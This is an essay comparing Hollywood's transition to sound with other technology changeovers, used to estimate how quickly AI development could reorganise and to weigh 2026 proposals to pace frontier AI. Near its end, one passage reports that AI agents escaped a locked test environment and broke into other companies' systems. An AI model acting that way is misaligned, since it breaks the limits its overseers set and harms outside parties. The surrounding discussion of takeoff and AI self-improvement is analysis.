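In *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, Hanssen (2020) assembled data on nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940 and compared how often careers ended in the silent era, during the transition and in the sound era. The comparison is needed because acting careers often end suddenly even when the technology stays the same. He found that careers ended substantially more often during the transition, among minor actors as well as major stars.

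Hanssen measured the hazard rate, the rate at which people still in an occupation leave it. In the working-paper version, he found that the rate was 30% to 50% lower in the silent era than in the transition, but only 10% lower in the sound era. An actor's risk of dropping out was therefore roughly 1.4 to 2 times as high during the transition as before it.

If sound had only removed the actors who could not speak well, the rate should have returned to its old level once they had gone. Hanssen concludes that sound raised the risk generally. But the Depression covered much of the same period, and comparing periods cannot by itself separate its effect from that of sound. Newcomers to film may also have raised the rate, since many of them would have had short careers in any era.

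Hanssen also calculated that the number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially in the sound era, partly because the new films increased demand. Acting thus became a larger but less secure occupation.

The extras who filled crowd scenes did worse. Because talkies had smaller casts, extras earned $333,000 less in 1928 than in 1927, according to Central Casting, the agency studios used to hire them. By 1930 the agency had 17,541 people registered and work for about 800 a day. This is compatible with Hanssen's result if his figures mainly cover actors in named parts.

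The popular story that sound ruined stars with bad voices explains only some of the declines. *The Birth of the Talkies* describes John Gilbert, whose slight voice made a preview audience laugh at his love scenes, and Vilma Banky and Pola Negri, whose accents counted against them. But Clara Bow, Mary Pickford and Colleen Moore had adequate voices and began well in talkies, then retired in the early 1930s as audiences' tastes moved away from their style. Buster Keaton and Harold Lloyd lost ground to a new kind of comedy based on spoken jokes. Gary Cooper and Joan Crawford became more popular with sound, and William Powell and Myrna Loy did much better than before.

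The legend therefore exaggerates how much voices mattered among the stars and leaves out the minor actors whose careers ended without anyone telling their stories.

### The people who gained

Projectionists were the first to gain from sound. In most unionised theatres, two licensed operators replaced one operator and a boy helper. The five largest theatre chains claimed that sound had created more jobs for projectionists than it had destroyed for musicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not confirm this. The claim looks doubtful, because the union representing projectionists, stagehands and studio mechanics grew by about 7,700 members between 1926 and 1931, fewer than the 10,000 musicians displaced.

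Some of that growth may also have come from promoting people who already worked in the booth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 69 operators and 34 assistants in Washington's white theatres became 107 operators. The assistants' pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40. None of these jobs went to displaced musicians through an arrangement between the unions.

The projectionists' advantage did not last. Their contracts began to expire in August 1930, and those in New York accepted a 25% pay cut spread over two years. *Labor Troubles* explains that the work had become easier by then. Few operators still handled discs, equipment broke down less often, and by April 1931 the studios were supplying prints with uniform sound levels, so operators no longer had to adjust the volume from a cue sheet.

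Stage actors already had the skill that studios suddenly needed. Equity, the stage actors' union, said the studios had brought in 2,800 newcomers for the talkies. The Picture Show Annual (1931) lists Claudette Colbert and Ann Harding among those whose first films led to more. Many had good reason to leave the theatre. The number of venues for touring plays had fallen from 1,500 to under 500 in the decade before sound. As talkies took their audiences, the number of resident drama companies fell from 140 in 1929 to 80 at the end of 1930.

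Stage experience did not give the newcomers much bargaining power. In June 1929 Equity called a slowdown to win a 48-hour week and a rule that its members would work only with other members. Several leading film actors opposed it, and the producers had plenty of other people to hire. After ten weeks, Cecil B. DeMille, speaking for the producers, said that production had reached its highest level ever.

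Writers and composers also came from New York. According to Black Gate, silent-film writers who had worked from plot outlines lost jobs to playwrights who could write dialogue. Figures for writers are hard to find. Every studio wanted songs for its musicals, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 to write for one film. Songwriters gained from the recordings that put theatre musicians out of work, because a song could reach every wired theatre without musicians there to play it.

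Sound engineers had the clearest shortage to benefit from, but it ended quickly. Carl Dreher wrote in the Cinematographic Annual (1930) that supply had caught up with demand after one to two years. By March 1930, many qualified engineers were out of work in Hollywood. He cited a *Variety* survey from that January showing 949 sound jobs in the western studios, including 193 at Warner Bros. and 147 at MGM.

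Outsiders had little chance at those jobs because studios gave priority to people from their other departments. Los Angeles also had few related jobs for outsiders to do while they waited. An engineer who read about the shortage in 1928, trained for a year and then moved west could easily have arrived after the shortage had ended.

### Which skills kept their value, and for how long

Theatre musicians could play as well in 1931 as in 1926, but their work lost its value because theatres no longer needed live music and a few hundred musicians could record enough for the whole country. Skills held their value better when each new film still required them, as with acting and songwriting, or when people had already learned in another industry what the studios now wanted. Workers who only operated the new machines did well until the machines became easier to use.

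The table shows how long each group had to react, counting from the major studios' contracts of May 1928 to the first date by which the group was clearly in trouble.

| Group | Sign of trouble | Months after May 1928 | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre musicians | At least 5,000 out of work, November 1929 | 18 | A few hundred jobs in radio and studios |
| Silent-film actors | Most of the majors' features all-talking, end of 1929 | 19 | Talkies, if their voice and style suited |
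| Sound engineers | Surplus in Hollywood, March 1930 | 22 | Few related jobs nearby |
| Projectionists | Contracts expiring and pay cuts, from August 1930 | 27 | The same job for less money |

These intervals are rough because each group's trouble built up gradually, but all are shorter than the three years from *The Jazz Singer* to all-sound production. They are also short compared with the time needed to learn a new profession. The musician who became a lawyer within a week could do so because he had started studying while the theatre was still paying him.

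Contracts gave some workers extra time but made the danger harder to judge. Washington's first cinema installed sound in December 1927, and every cinema in the city had it by the middle of 1930, but the musicians kept their jobs until a new agreement took effect that October. Although they had almost three years' warning that the technology could replace them, the Bureau found that most of the musicians were severely shocked by the dismissals, which came all at once, when everyone was looking for the same few jobs.

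## Comparing sound with slower and faster changeovers

The studios changed so fast that workers had little time to react, and that speed is also why people still tell the story. Using it as a precedent therefore risks selection bias. Suppose twenty industries replaced their methods. Most took ten years or more, one took three years, and later writers mainly described the fast one. A forecaster who relied on those writers would expect a changeover to take three years when ten or more was normal. Learning more about Hollywood cannot correct this bias.

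The film trade made the same mistake. In 1930, with the change to sound still recent, informed observers expected that within months half of Hollywood's features would have at least some scenes in colour. Colour films did not outnumber black-and-white ones in America until the mid-1950s.

### Sound film in other countries

Film industries abroad adopted much the same equipment under different conditions, so comparing them shows how much the conditions mattered. The comparison is imperfect because countries that started later could buy better machines and learn from Hollywood's mistakes.

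British cinemas started converting to sound after American ones but caught up. *The Jazz Singer* reached London in September 1928, and the British Silent Film Festival's *Raising the roof* names *The Terror*, released that November, as the first fully synchronised film shown in Britain. By the end of 1930, more than 60% of British cinemas had sound, about the same share as in the United States. In Brighton, the first two cinemas reopened with sound on 1 July 1929 and the last converted in 1932, according to Brighton History.

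They managed this despite practical problems that Brown (1931) described for American projectionists in *Installation of "Sound" in Great Britain*. Western Electric had to train British radio engineers in two weeks, under the supervision of an American "Flying Squad". Its equipment ran on 110-volt alternating current, but the electricity supply could vary from one street to the next, and some cinemas needed ten machines to convert and store the power. Builders sometimes had to strengthen a floor with girders and concrete as part of a job lasting five or six days. In many newer cinemas, the screen was too close to the back wall for the loudspeakers to fit behind it.

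British cinema owners put up with all this because they depended on Hollywood, which was giving up silent films. *The Film World* (The Times, January 1930) reported that nearly all the talking films shown in Britain so far had been American. British producers had started late because they lacked recording apparatus, for which foreigners held the main patents. The owners also wanted to save on wages. *When Squawkies Became Talkies*, a study of the British Musicians' Union, says they wanted to dismiss their orchestras as soon as they could.

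Germany began later than the United States but changed at about the same speed. Helmers's *The Transition from the Silent into the Sound Era in German Cinema* reports eight sound films and 175 silent ones for 1929. In 1932 Germany made 132 sound films and no silent ones.

The German industry started late even though it had the technology. Three German engineers began work on Tri-Ergon, a sound-on-film system, in 1918. Ufa, the leading German studio, took it up in 1925, but the sound failed during the premiere of its first short film using the system that December, and the audience jeered. *The Emergence of German Sound Film* says that Ufa then abandoned the project. Helmers adds that the industry was reluctant to tamper with silent films while they were selling well at home and abroad.

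Patents then shaped Germany's change to sound. Two German companies, Tobis and Klangfilm, formed a cartel in 1929 to control sound equipment. Film Daily Year Book reported that a court ruling had held up American sound films and equipment, which left German producers with no foreign competition in German cinemas wired for sound. But Wolffsohn (1930), in *Germany*, complained that the patent wars were a heavy burden on an industry that already had to find enormous sums for sound. In July 1930 the German cartel and the American companies met in Paris and divided the world's markets between them. The dispute may have delayed Germany somewhat in 1929, but it also gave German studios a protected market to start in. As in America, the large companies coped best, and many small producers and independent cinema chains could not raise the money to convert.

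Japan took about ten years to change over to sound. Its first successful talkie appeared in 1931, but Freiberg, in *sound in japan*, reports that 81% of the films made in 1933 were still silent. Home Ministry figures that she quotes show 1,626 talkies and 916 silent films in 1937, and 1,362 talkies and 701 silent films in 1938. *Early Japanese Sound Film Aesthetics at Shochiku and Nikkatsu* (2024) says that sound films became a majority in 1935, counting silent films with a recorded soundtrack as sound films, and that studios made some silent films as late as 1941. According to Follows, sound films became a majority in Japan in 1941, which is hard to reconcile with the ministry's figures. However, the ministry's totals are so high that they probably include shorts, and features may have changed over at a different pace.

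The usual explanation for Japan's slow change is the benshi, a live narrator who told the story, spoke the characters' lines and supplied some of the sound effects. In *Ozu's silent talkie*, Bordwell gives the resistance of benshi associations as one reason for the delay. But American musicians also resisted, with strikes and a national advertising campaign, and hardly delayed the change. Unlike most pit musicians, the best benshi could fill a theatre on their own reputation. Silent films with live narration stayed so profitable that two companies founded in the 1930s specialised in making them. One, Daito, made about 100 films a year and supplied 450 theatres.

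*Early Japanese Sound Film Aesthetics* gives money as the main reason for Japan's slow conversion. Sound films reportedly cost three times as much as silent ones, and Japanese studios specialised in making cheap films quickly. A studio short of capital had little reason to borrow for sound while its silent films were selling. Japanese cinemas also depended much less on Hollywood than British ones did. In 1935, 1,117 of the country's 1,586 cinemas showed only Japanese films, so the end of American silent production did not affect them. The largest Japanese companies had nevertheless converted fully by the mid-1930s, and the smaller ones account for much of the long delay.

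In the Soviet Union, the state determined how fast the film industry changed to sound. According to *The Voice of Technology and the End of Soviet Silent Film*, from the University of Illinois, the Communist Party reorganised the industry under a single agency in 1929, the first sound films went into production in 1930 and the first sound features were released in 1931. But the first Five-Year Plan brought a ban on foreign film equipment, so Soviet engineers needed time to develop their own, and even well-known directors had to queue for it. In May 1933, less than 1% of Soviet projectors could play sound.

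Soviet silent production lasted at least until 1935, when a Moscow studio finished *Space Flight*, an ambitious film about a trip to the Moon. University of Chicago's *Racing Films and a Lagging Industry* describes studios challenging each other to production races that year while the industry fell behind its plan. In June the trade newspaper praised a crew for completing more than 15 minutes of sound film in one shift, when the norm was three to four minutes a day. The industry was centrally directed and often urged to work faster, but it was short of machines.

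Conditions outside the technology could therefore stretch the change to sound from three years or less to about ten. The quick countries had a supplier able to deliver and cinemas that would lose customers without sound. Japan had few such cinemas, and the Soviet Union had no such supplier. These are only four countries, and they are not independent tests because Hollywood influenced all of them.

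### Colour and widescreen

Colour spread much more slowly than sound. Follows's *When did colour films eclipse black-and-white films?* covers 377,967 features from around the world and finds that barely 1% of those from 1936 were in colour. The share took another twenty years to reach a fifth, then rose from 30.5% in 1965 to 91% in 1974. The main obstacle in the 1940s and 1950s was cost, because a colour film needed nearly three times the budget of a black-and-white one.

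American studios first made more colour films than black-and-white ones in 1954, but black-and-white regained the lead from 1956 to 1962. A cinema that could show one kind of film could show the other, so producers could decide film by film whether colour was worth the money. The final shift to colour was quick, with its share of American production rising from 54% in 1966 to 94% in 1970 as colour television spread.

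An industry that makes one change quickly will not necessarily make the next one quickly. Japan adopted sound much more slowly than Britain, but it reached a majority of colour films in 1961, five years before Britain did. Street, Johnston and colleagues date the British change to colour from the introduction of Eastmancolor film in 1954 to complete adoption by the end of the 1960s.

Widescreen was ready in 1930, but the American producers jointly postponed it. Wider pictures would have required new projectors and often a rebuilt auditorium, just after theatre owners had paid for sound. Exhibitors Herald reported a similar consensus in the British trade for "concerted action" to delay the wide screen until the industry had recovered from the disruption of sound. Widescreen films did not become common until the 1950s.

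Producers had also agreed in February 1927 to delay adopting sound, but Warner Bros. and Fox had not joined the agreement and kept releasing sound films. An agreement to delay is much easier to keep when no competitor is already winning customers with the new product. The money and effort spent on one change can also make an industry less willing to begin another.

### Digital cameras and projectors

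American film-makers had digital cameras long before most of them wanted to use them. *Technology Adoption and Career Concerns*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (Goehring, Mezzanotti and Ravid, 2024), dates the first full-length film shot digitally to 1987. Only about 21% of films were shot digitally in 2008, but more than 94% were by 2018.

The economists used the Internet Movie Database to identify the cameras used on films that had earned at least $10,000 in American cinemas, then compared the directors' careers. First-time directors were more than three times as likely as very experienced ones to shoot digitally. The economists attribute this to new directors having little to lose. About 70% of the directors in the sample never made a second film, so a safe, average picture was unlikely to save a career, whereas a risky one might stand out. An established director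 already knew how to work with film and could expect further jobs without taking the risk.

Goehring and colleagues found that technical experience encouraged adoption separately from career stage, and that a director's age did not explain the gap between new and established directors. New directors might also have chosen digital cameras because they had less money. The gap came mostly from the years up to 2006, before digital projection gave studios a strong financial reason to prefer digital cameras. That timing supports the researchers' explanation, because career risk should matter most while a technology is unproven and directors are free to choose.

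The lack of digital projectors slowed the switch to digital cameras. As long as theatres showed film, a studio that shot digitally still had to transfer the picture to film, and lost much of the saving. The first digital projectors, in 1999, cost around $250,000, and theatre owners said they could not afford them without help. Only 2,200 of about 38,000 American screens were digital in 2007. Studios then agreed to pay a fee for each digital copy they sent out, which helped theatres finance the projectors. By 2012 about 33,000 screens were digital, out of fewer than 40,000.

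Digital projection mainly saved money for the studios, so it spread slowly until the studios shared the savings with theatre owners, who had to buy the projectors. In 1928, theatre owners bought sound equipment without such a subsidy because sound brought in customers.

### Steam engines, electric motors and AI

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argued in 2024 that large technological transitions take decades or longer and that the transition to AI will too. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. Steam engines took more than fifty years to become common in factories and about a hundred to drive ships and locomotives, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries later. The early engines produced only back-and-forth motion, burned a lot of coal and were as large as a shed, and engineers had to overcome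 these limits one by one.

His other main example is the electric motor, which dates from the late 1800s but did not transform factories for about fifty years. Factory owners gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large motor. The benefit came from redesigning the whole factory, giving every machine its own motor and then arranging the building to suit the flow of materials.

Several readers replied that engines and motors helped people to work, whereas AI might replace the worker. One had planned to commission artists to draw decorative initials for a website, but dropped the idea overnight once image generators were good enough. Another compared a sufficiently capable AI to an educated immigrant, who can join an economy within months because nobody has to redesign the economy first. Others expected AI to do much of the engineering needed for its own adoption.

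The website shows that a single buyer can switch overnight, but its owner had no factory or workforce to reorganise. About half of the theatre musicians lost their jobs within two years, which is better evidence for the readers' side.

Much of the difference between Crawford's decades and Hollywood's three years comes from the starting date. Crawford counts from the first practical machine, and by that measure sound film also took more than thirty years. The claim about AI counts only from a capability jump, which would exclude the long period of improvement to the steam engine. The electric motor is a more serious challenge to the claim, because it worked well for decades before most factories were organised to take advantage of it.

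Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on people's beliefs about how technology changes and what period a prediction should cover. Two people could agree about every current AI system and still make very different forecasts if one starts from the steam engine and the other from sound film.

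### Counting sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to count cases instead of relying on such favourite examples. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the full results of the search that Grace summarised. The researchers collected possible cases from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for historical data on a measure of progress in each.

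AI Impacts expressed each jump as the number of years by which it beat the earlier trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. On that trend, it would now be at 610. If it is at 800 instead, it is 190 units ahead, which is 95 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts recorded jumps of more than ten years, classed those of at least a hundred years as large, and called a jump robust if it was clearly a break with the earlier trend.

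Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had a large and robust one. Over the years studied, a trend had on average about one large, robust jump every thousand years. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of trend. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six measures that came closer to capturing how well a product did its job. Six is a small sample, but the result suggests that a large jump in one feature often brings a much smaller improvement in what people bought the product to do.

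AI Impacts treats 32% as something like an upper limit for technologies in general, because it searched where jumps seemed likely. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the reply based on a Wikipedia list, estimates that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. An AI Impacts researcher commented that their own search had included eight of the reply's 50 technologies and found jumps in only three of those eight.

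The same discussion shows that whether a change counts as a jump depends on what people measure. The author suggested that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. Critics answered that OpenAI had spent more money to follow a known relationship between a model's size and its accuracy at predicting text. Another reader accepted this about GPT-3 but pointed out that a model could stay on trend in predicting text and still leap ahead in reasoning or programming, which might matter more.

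Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the AI Impacts search to support its working assumption that AI capability will not leap far ahead of what gradual increases in computing power and research effort would produce. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, since jumps were rare in any given year even in a count biased towards them. But Google DeepMind also takes seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, in which case capability could rise very quickly even if progress for each unit of effort stayed steady.

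These base rates help to estimate whether a capability jump will occur, but not how long an industry would take to reorganise after one.

### Ten per cent to ninety per cent

The table compares how long each change took to go from 10% to 90%, calculated from a logistic curve fitted to the available shares. Germany's figure is only an upper limit, because its share of sound films went from 4% to 100% in three years. The table omits Britain and the Soviet Union for lack of comparable yearly figures.

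| Change | What changed | Years of data | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in the United States | New features | 1927–30 | 1.8 |
| Sound in Germany | New films | 1929–32 | Less than 3 |
| Sound in the United States | Theatres | 1928–30 | 2.6 to 4.6 |
| Digital projection in the United States | Screens | 2007–12 | About 5 |
| Sound in Japan | New films | 1933–38 | About 10 |
| Digital cameras in the United States | New films | 2008–18 | About 11 |
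| Colour worldwide | New films | 1936–74 | About 26 |

The figures for the slower changeovers are the least certain. The Japanese data run only from 19% to 66%, so both ends of the curve are extrapolated. Digital cameras may have passed 90% well before 2018, in which case the 11-year figure is too long. Colour spread so unevenly that a curve fitted only to 1965 and 1974 gives 13 years instead of 26. None of these corrections would bring the slower changeovers close to two years.

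American studios' change to sound was therefore the fastest of the five changes in production, except possibly Germany's. The median of the five is about ten years. The change to sound in American theatres was much less unusual, since they took up digital projection almost as quickly. The table leaves out the widescreen films of 1930, which never spread far enough to measure, so it too is biased towards changes that succeeded.

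## Matching the parts of the film industry to AI development

American studios switched to sound in about three years, partly because an outside supplier sold the same system to all of them. Theatres took longer because each needed its own installation. Each part of the film industry has a rough counterpart in AI development, but where a counterpart works differently, three years may be too long or too short an estimate for reordering AI development.

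### Chip suppliers and model providers

Western Electric's nearest counterpart is Nvidia, which sells the chips that many developers use to train and run their models. Both companies were established in another business first (telephones for Western Electric, computer graphics for Nvidia), and both became suppliers to competing companies. A shortage at either could hold up a whole industry, as it did in 1928, when orders for sound equipment were six months behind.

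Unlike Nvidia, Western Electric also sold the new method. A studio that signed with its subsidiary ERPI got recording machines, engineers to service them and the right to use the patents, at the same rates as every other studio. Nvidia sells chips that run whatever method a developer already has. A much better way to train models would probably come from one of the developers, which correspond to the studios, and that developer would have good reason to keep it secret.

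Competitors would then have to work out the method, hire people who knew it or copy the results. They could copy through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. Willison (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation can reproduce much of what a model does, but it reveals little about how the original developer trained that model. A follower might therefore keep selling a competitive product for a while without changing its production regime.

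For businesses that use AI, a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic is a closer match for Western Electric, because it sells them something they could not build. The provider is also the equivalent of a studio, so it can change its methods and supply the result to customers without waiting for another company to equip them.

### Studios, stages and data centres

The studios and the frontier developers are the best match. Both groups consist of a few large companies that make similar products by similar methods and hire from the same small pool of specialists. But the studios did little research on sound, and their heads had seen earlier sound systems fail. Frontier developers employ researchers to look for better methods and follow each other's releases closely, so they would probably need much less time than the studios' fifteen months to decide whether a sudden advance was real. They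 also have less to protect, because a developer has only a few months to profit from a model before competitors catch up, while silent films still earned money in small towns in 1929.

Soundproof stages correspond less well to data centres. A glass-roofed silent stage could not be used for sound until builders enclosed it. A data centre could switch to a different training method with new software if the method suited the chips it already had. If the method needed far more chips, or a different kind, developers would have to wait for factories, buildings and electricity.

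Data centres also cost far more relative to their industry than sound stages did. MGM's two new sound stages cost less than a tenth of what its parent company earned in 1930. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI build-out the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. Financially, data centres are more like the theatre chains that Paramount and Fox bought in the 1920s. A jump that made computing power less important would reduce the value of data centres, and any developer that had borrowed heavily to build them would be in financial trouble even if it learned the new method quickly.

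### Theatres and the businesses that use AI

In 1927 ERPI needed up to six weeks to wire one theatre for sound, whereas a business that reaches an AI model over the internet can use a new one as soon as the provider releases it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* makes a similar point about the World Wide Web, which spread rapidly in the 1990s because many people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI providers inherited this equipment.

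Quick delivery would help developers as well as their customers. Film studios had to keep making silent versions for theatres not yet wired for sound. An AI developer might keep an old model running for customers who had built software around it, but would not need to produce new models by the old method.

Businesses can obtain a new AI model faster than theatres could install sound equipment, but many may take longer to reorganise around it. Once a theatre had its loudspeakers, most of the change was over, because it sold the same seats to the same public. A hospital with access to a better model still has to decide which tasks to give it, how to check the results and who is responsible for mistakes.

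### Licences, paid access and open weights

Paid access to a model works somewhat like an ERPI licence. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, sets the terms and can turn customers away. A developer that releases open weights publishes the model's adjustable numbers so that anyone can download and run it. The nearest equivalent in film was the cheaper equipment from ERPI's competitors.

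ERPI could hold those competitors back for a few months by restricting who could play the majors' films, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to Axios, American developers and policymakers fear that open-weight models from China are catching up and putting advanced capabilities beyond any company's or government's control. American companies disagree about what to do. Before the pacing letter of July 2026, other companies had signed a letter supporting open weights, but Anthropic had not. In Anthropic's reply, recorded by Willison, Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said that the company had never advocated a ban.

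ERPI's contracts also required studios to share their improvements in sound recording. Paid access to a model and open weights usually carry no such requirement. Someone who downloads a model gets the finished product but may learn little about the data and experiments used to make it. Open weights would therefore spread a new capability faster than they would spread the method for producing it.

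### The 1927 agreement and the proposals to slow AI

The five producers who agreed to wait in 1927 mainly wanted better terms from suppliers, whereas the people proposing to slow AI are worried about safety. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July, whose signatories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

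The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter acknowledged that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

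In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to slow down now. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law to make them do so and proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

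The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new model to help build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic adopted only 14. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The film industry's wait likewise gave ERPI time to improve its equipment.

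Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses a 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Anthropic's model, Claude, once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The actual delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

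Amodei's motives have also come under suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The film precedent partly supports this suspicion, since the five producers presented a bargaining tactic as a public benefit. But Anthropic has delayed its own work, a disadvantage that a purely self-interested leader would have avoided.

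The 1927 agreement lasted its full year because the studios lost little by waiting and any breach would have been obvious. The table compares the studios' circumstances with those of AI developers in late 2026.

| 1927 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Demand was weak, and some theatres were cancelling sound | Customers and investors are pressing for new models |
| Five companies, whose film releases anyone could see | A few leading companies, which can train and use models in private |
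| A fixed term of one year | No agreed starting point or term |
| Members expected better equipment and terms in return for waiting | Companies that refuse to wait would share in the safety benefits |
| Warner Bros. and Fox stayed outside, but had not yet won over the public | Chinese developers are close behind |

Of the conditions that helped in 1927, only the small number of leading companies clearly remains. Verification is much harder now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's requirements for a meaningful slowdown. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded to the July letter by recommending that the American government prepare verification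 measures through its talks with China.

The closest the companies have come to a joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes one page of voluntary commitments, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but reports no commitment to slow down. A law could provide what the accord lacks. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks a law is more likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House might resist it.

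Without a law, the likely result is a series of short delays by individual companies. A capability jump would make an agreement harder to keep, because the first developer to exploit the jump could gain so much, but it might also frighten people into acting. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, and the incident led it to pause training. Sound film gave the studios no comparable reason to stop.

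### The case for slower change

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the best-known argument for gradual change, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which both of them reviewed in draft, summarises their four stages of progress: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and habits adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

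It takes so long, in their view, because the early stages depend on lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement on real roads, where mistakes were dangerous. Much of what an AI system would need to know at work is also hard to obtain, because companies keep it secret or their employees have never written it down.

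Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging AI by its test scores or its number of users. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old and are poor evidence of current use, but the distinction between trying a tool and depending on it still matters.

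Forecasts suggest how long the gap between AI capability and use might be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, it was 2116. Question wording can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, which would explain only a small part of the 69-year difference.

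Most of this argument concerns AI's counterpart to the theatres, organisations such as hospitals. They could take decades to reorganise even if frontier developers replaced their own methods in two years. But Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the developers will find new methods quickly, in a passage quoted in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argue that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and have now spent most of a decade on one design, the transformer, despite its known limitations. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

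Such conformity could delay a capability jump, but would do less to slow its spread afterwards. Researchers who had ignored an unfashionable idea would have a strong reason to try it once a competitor had made it work in a model. The studios likewise ignored sound for years and then adopted it together.

By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. They describe these as first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

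### The case for faster change

An AI model can write code and run experiments for its successor, so one improvement may bring the next one sooner, whereas a talking picture could not design a quieter camera or help to invent colour film. Takeoff usually means a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems do much of the research that improves them. People who expect a slow takeoff think it would last years or decades, while those who expect a fast one think it would last months or less.

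The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects such a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group argues that a technology's most eager users set its pace far more than its most cautious ones do. Hospitals may spend years approving a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

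AI developers are the keenest users of AI. They face little regulation, understand the technology and can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it. No film studio had a similar advantage. Warner Bros. could show its films in its own theatres, but showing them there did not help its engineers build better microphones.

Some acceleration has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The evaluator METR found a smaller effect on the models themselves, which were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. A rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be true:

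S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/f)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, f is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up for the whole job. If AI made 57% of the work eight times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go twice as fast. Even if that 57% took no time, the whole job would go only 2.3 times as fast. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to speed up at least 90% of the work. The 57% is only an illustration, because the amount of code is a poor measure of useful progress.

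The remaining steps include choosing what to investigate, waiting for long training runs and building data centres. For a fast takeoff, AI would also have to shorten or avoid most of these. The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently capable system could do so, and could even persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Anthropic is more guarded, and says AI able to build its own successor without human help does not yet exist and "is not inevitable".

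### How each side answers the other

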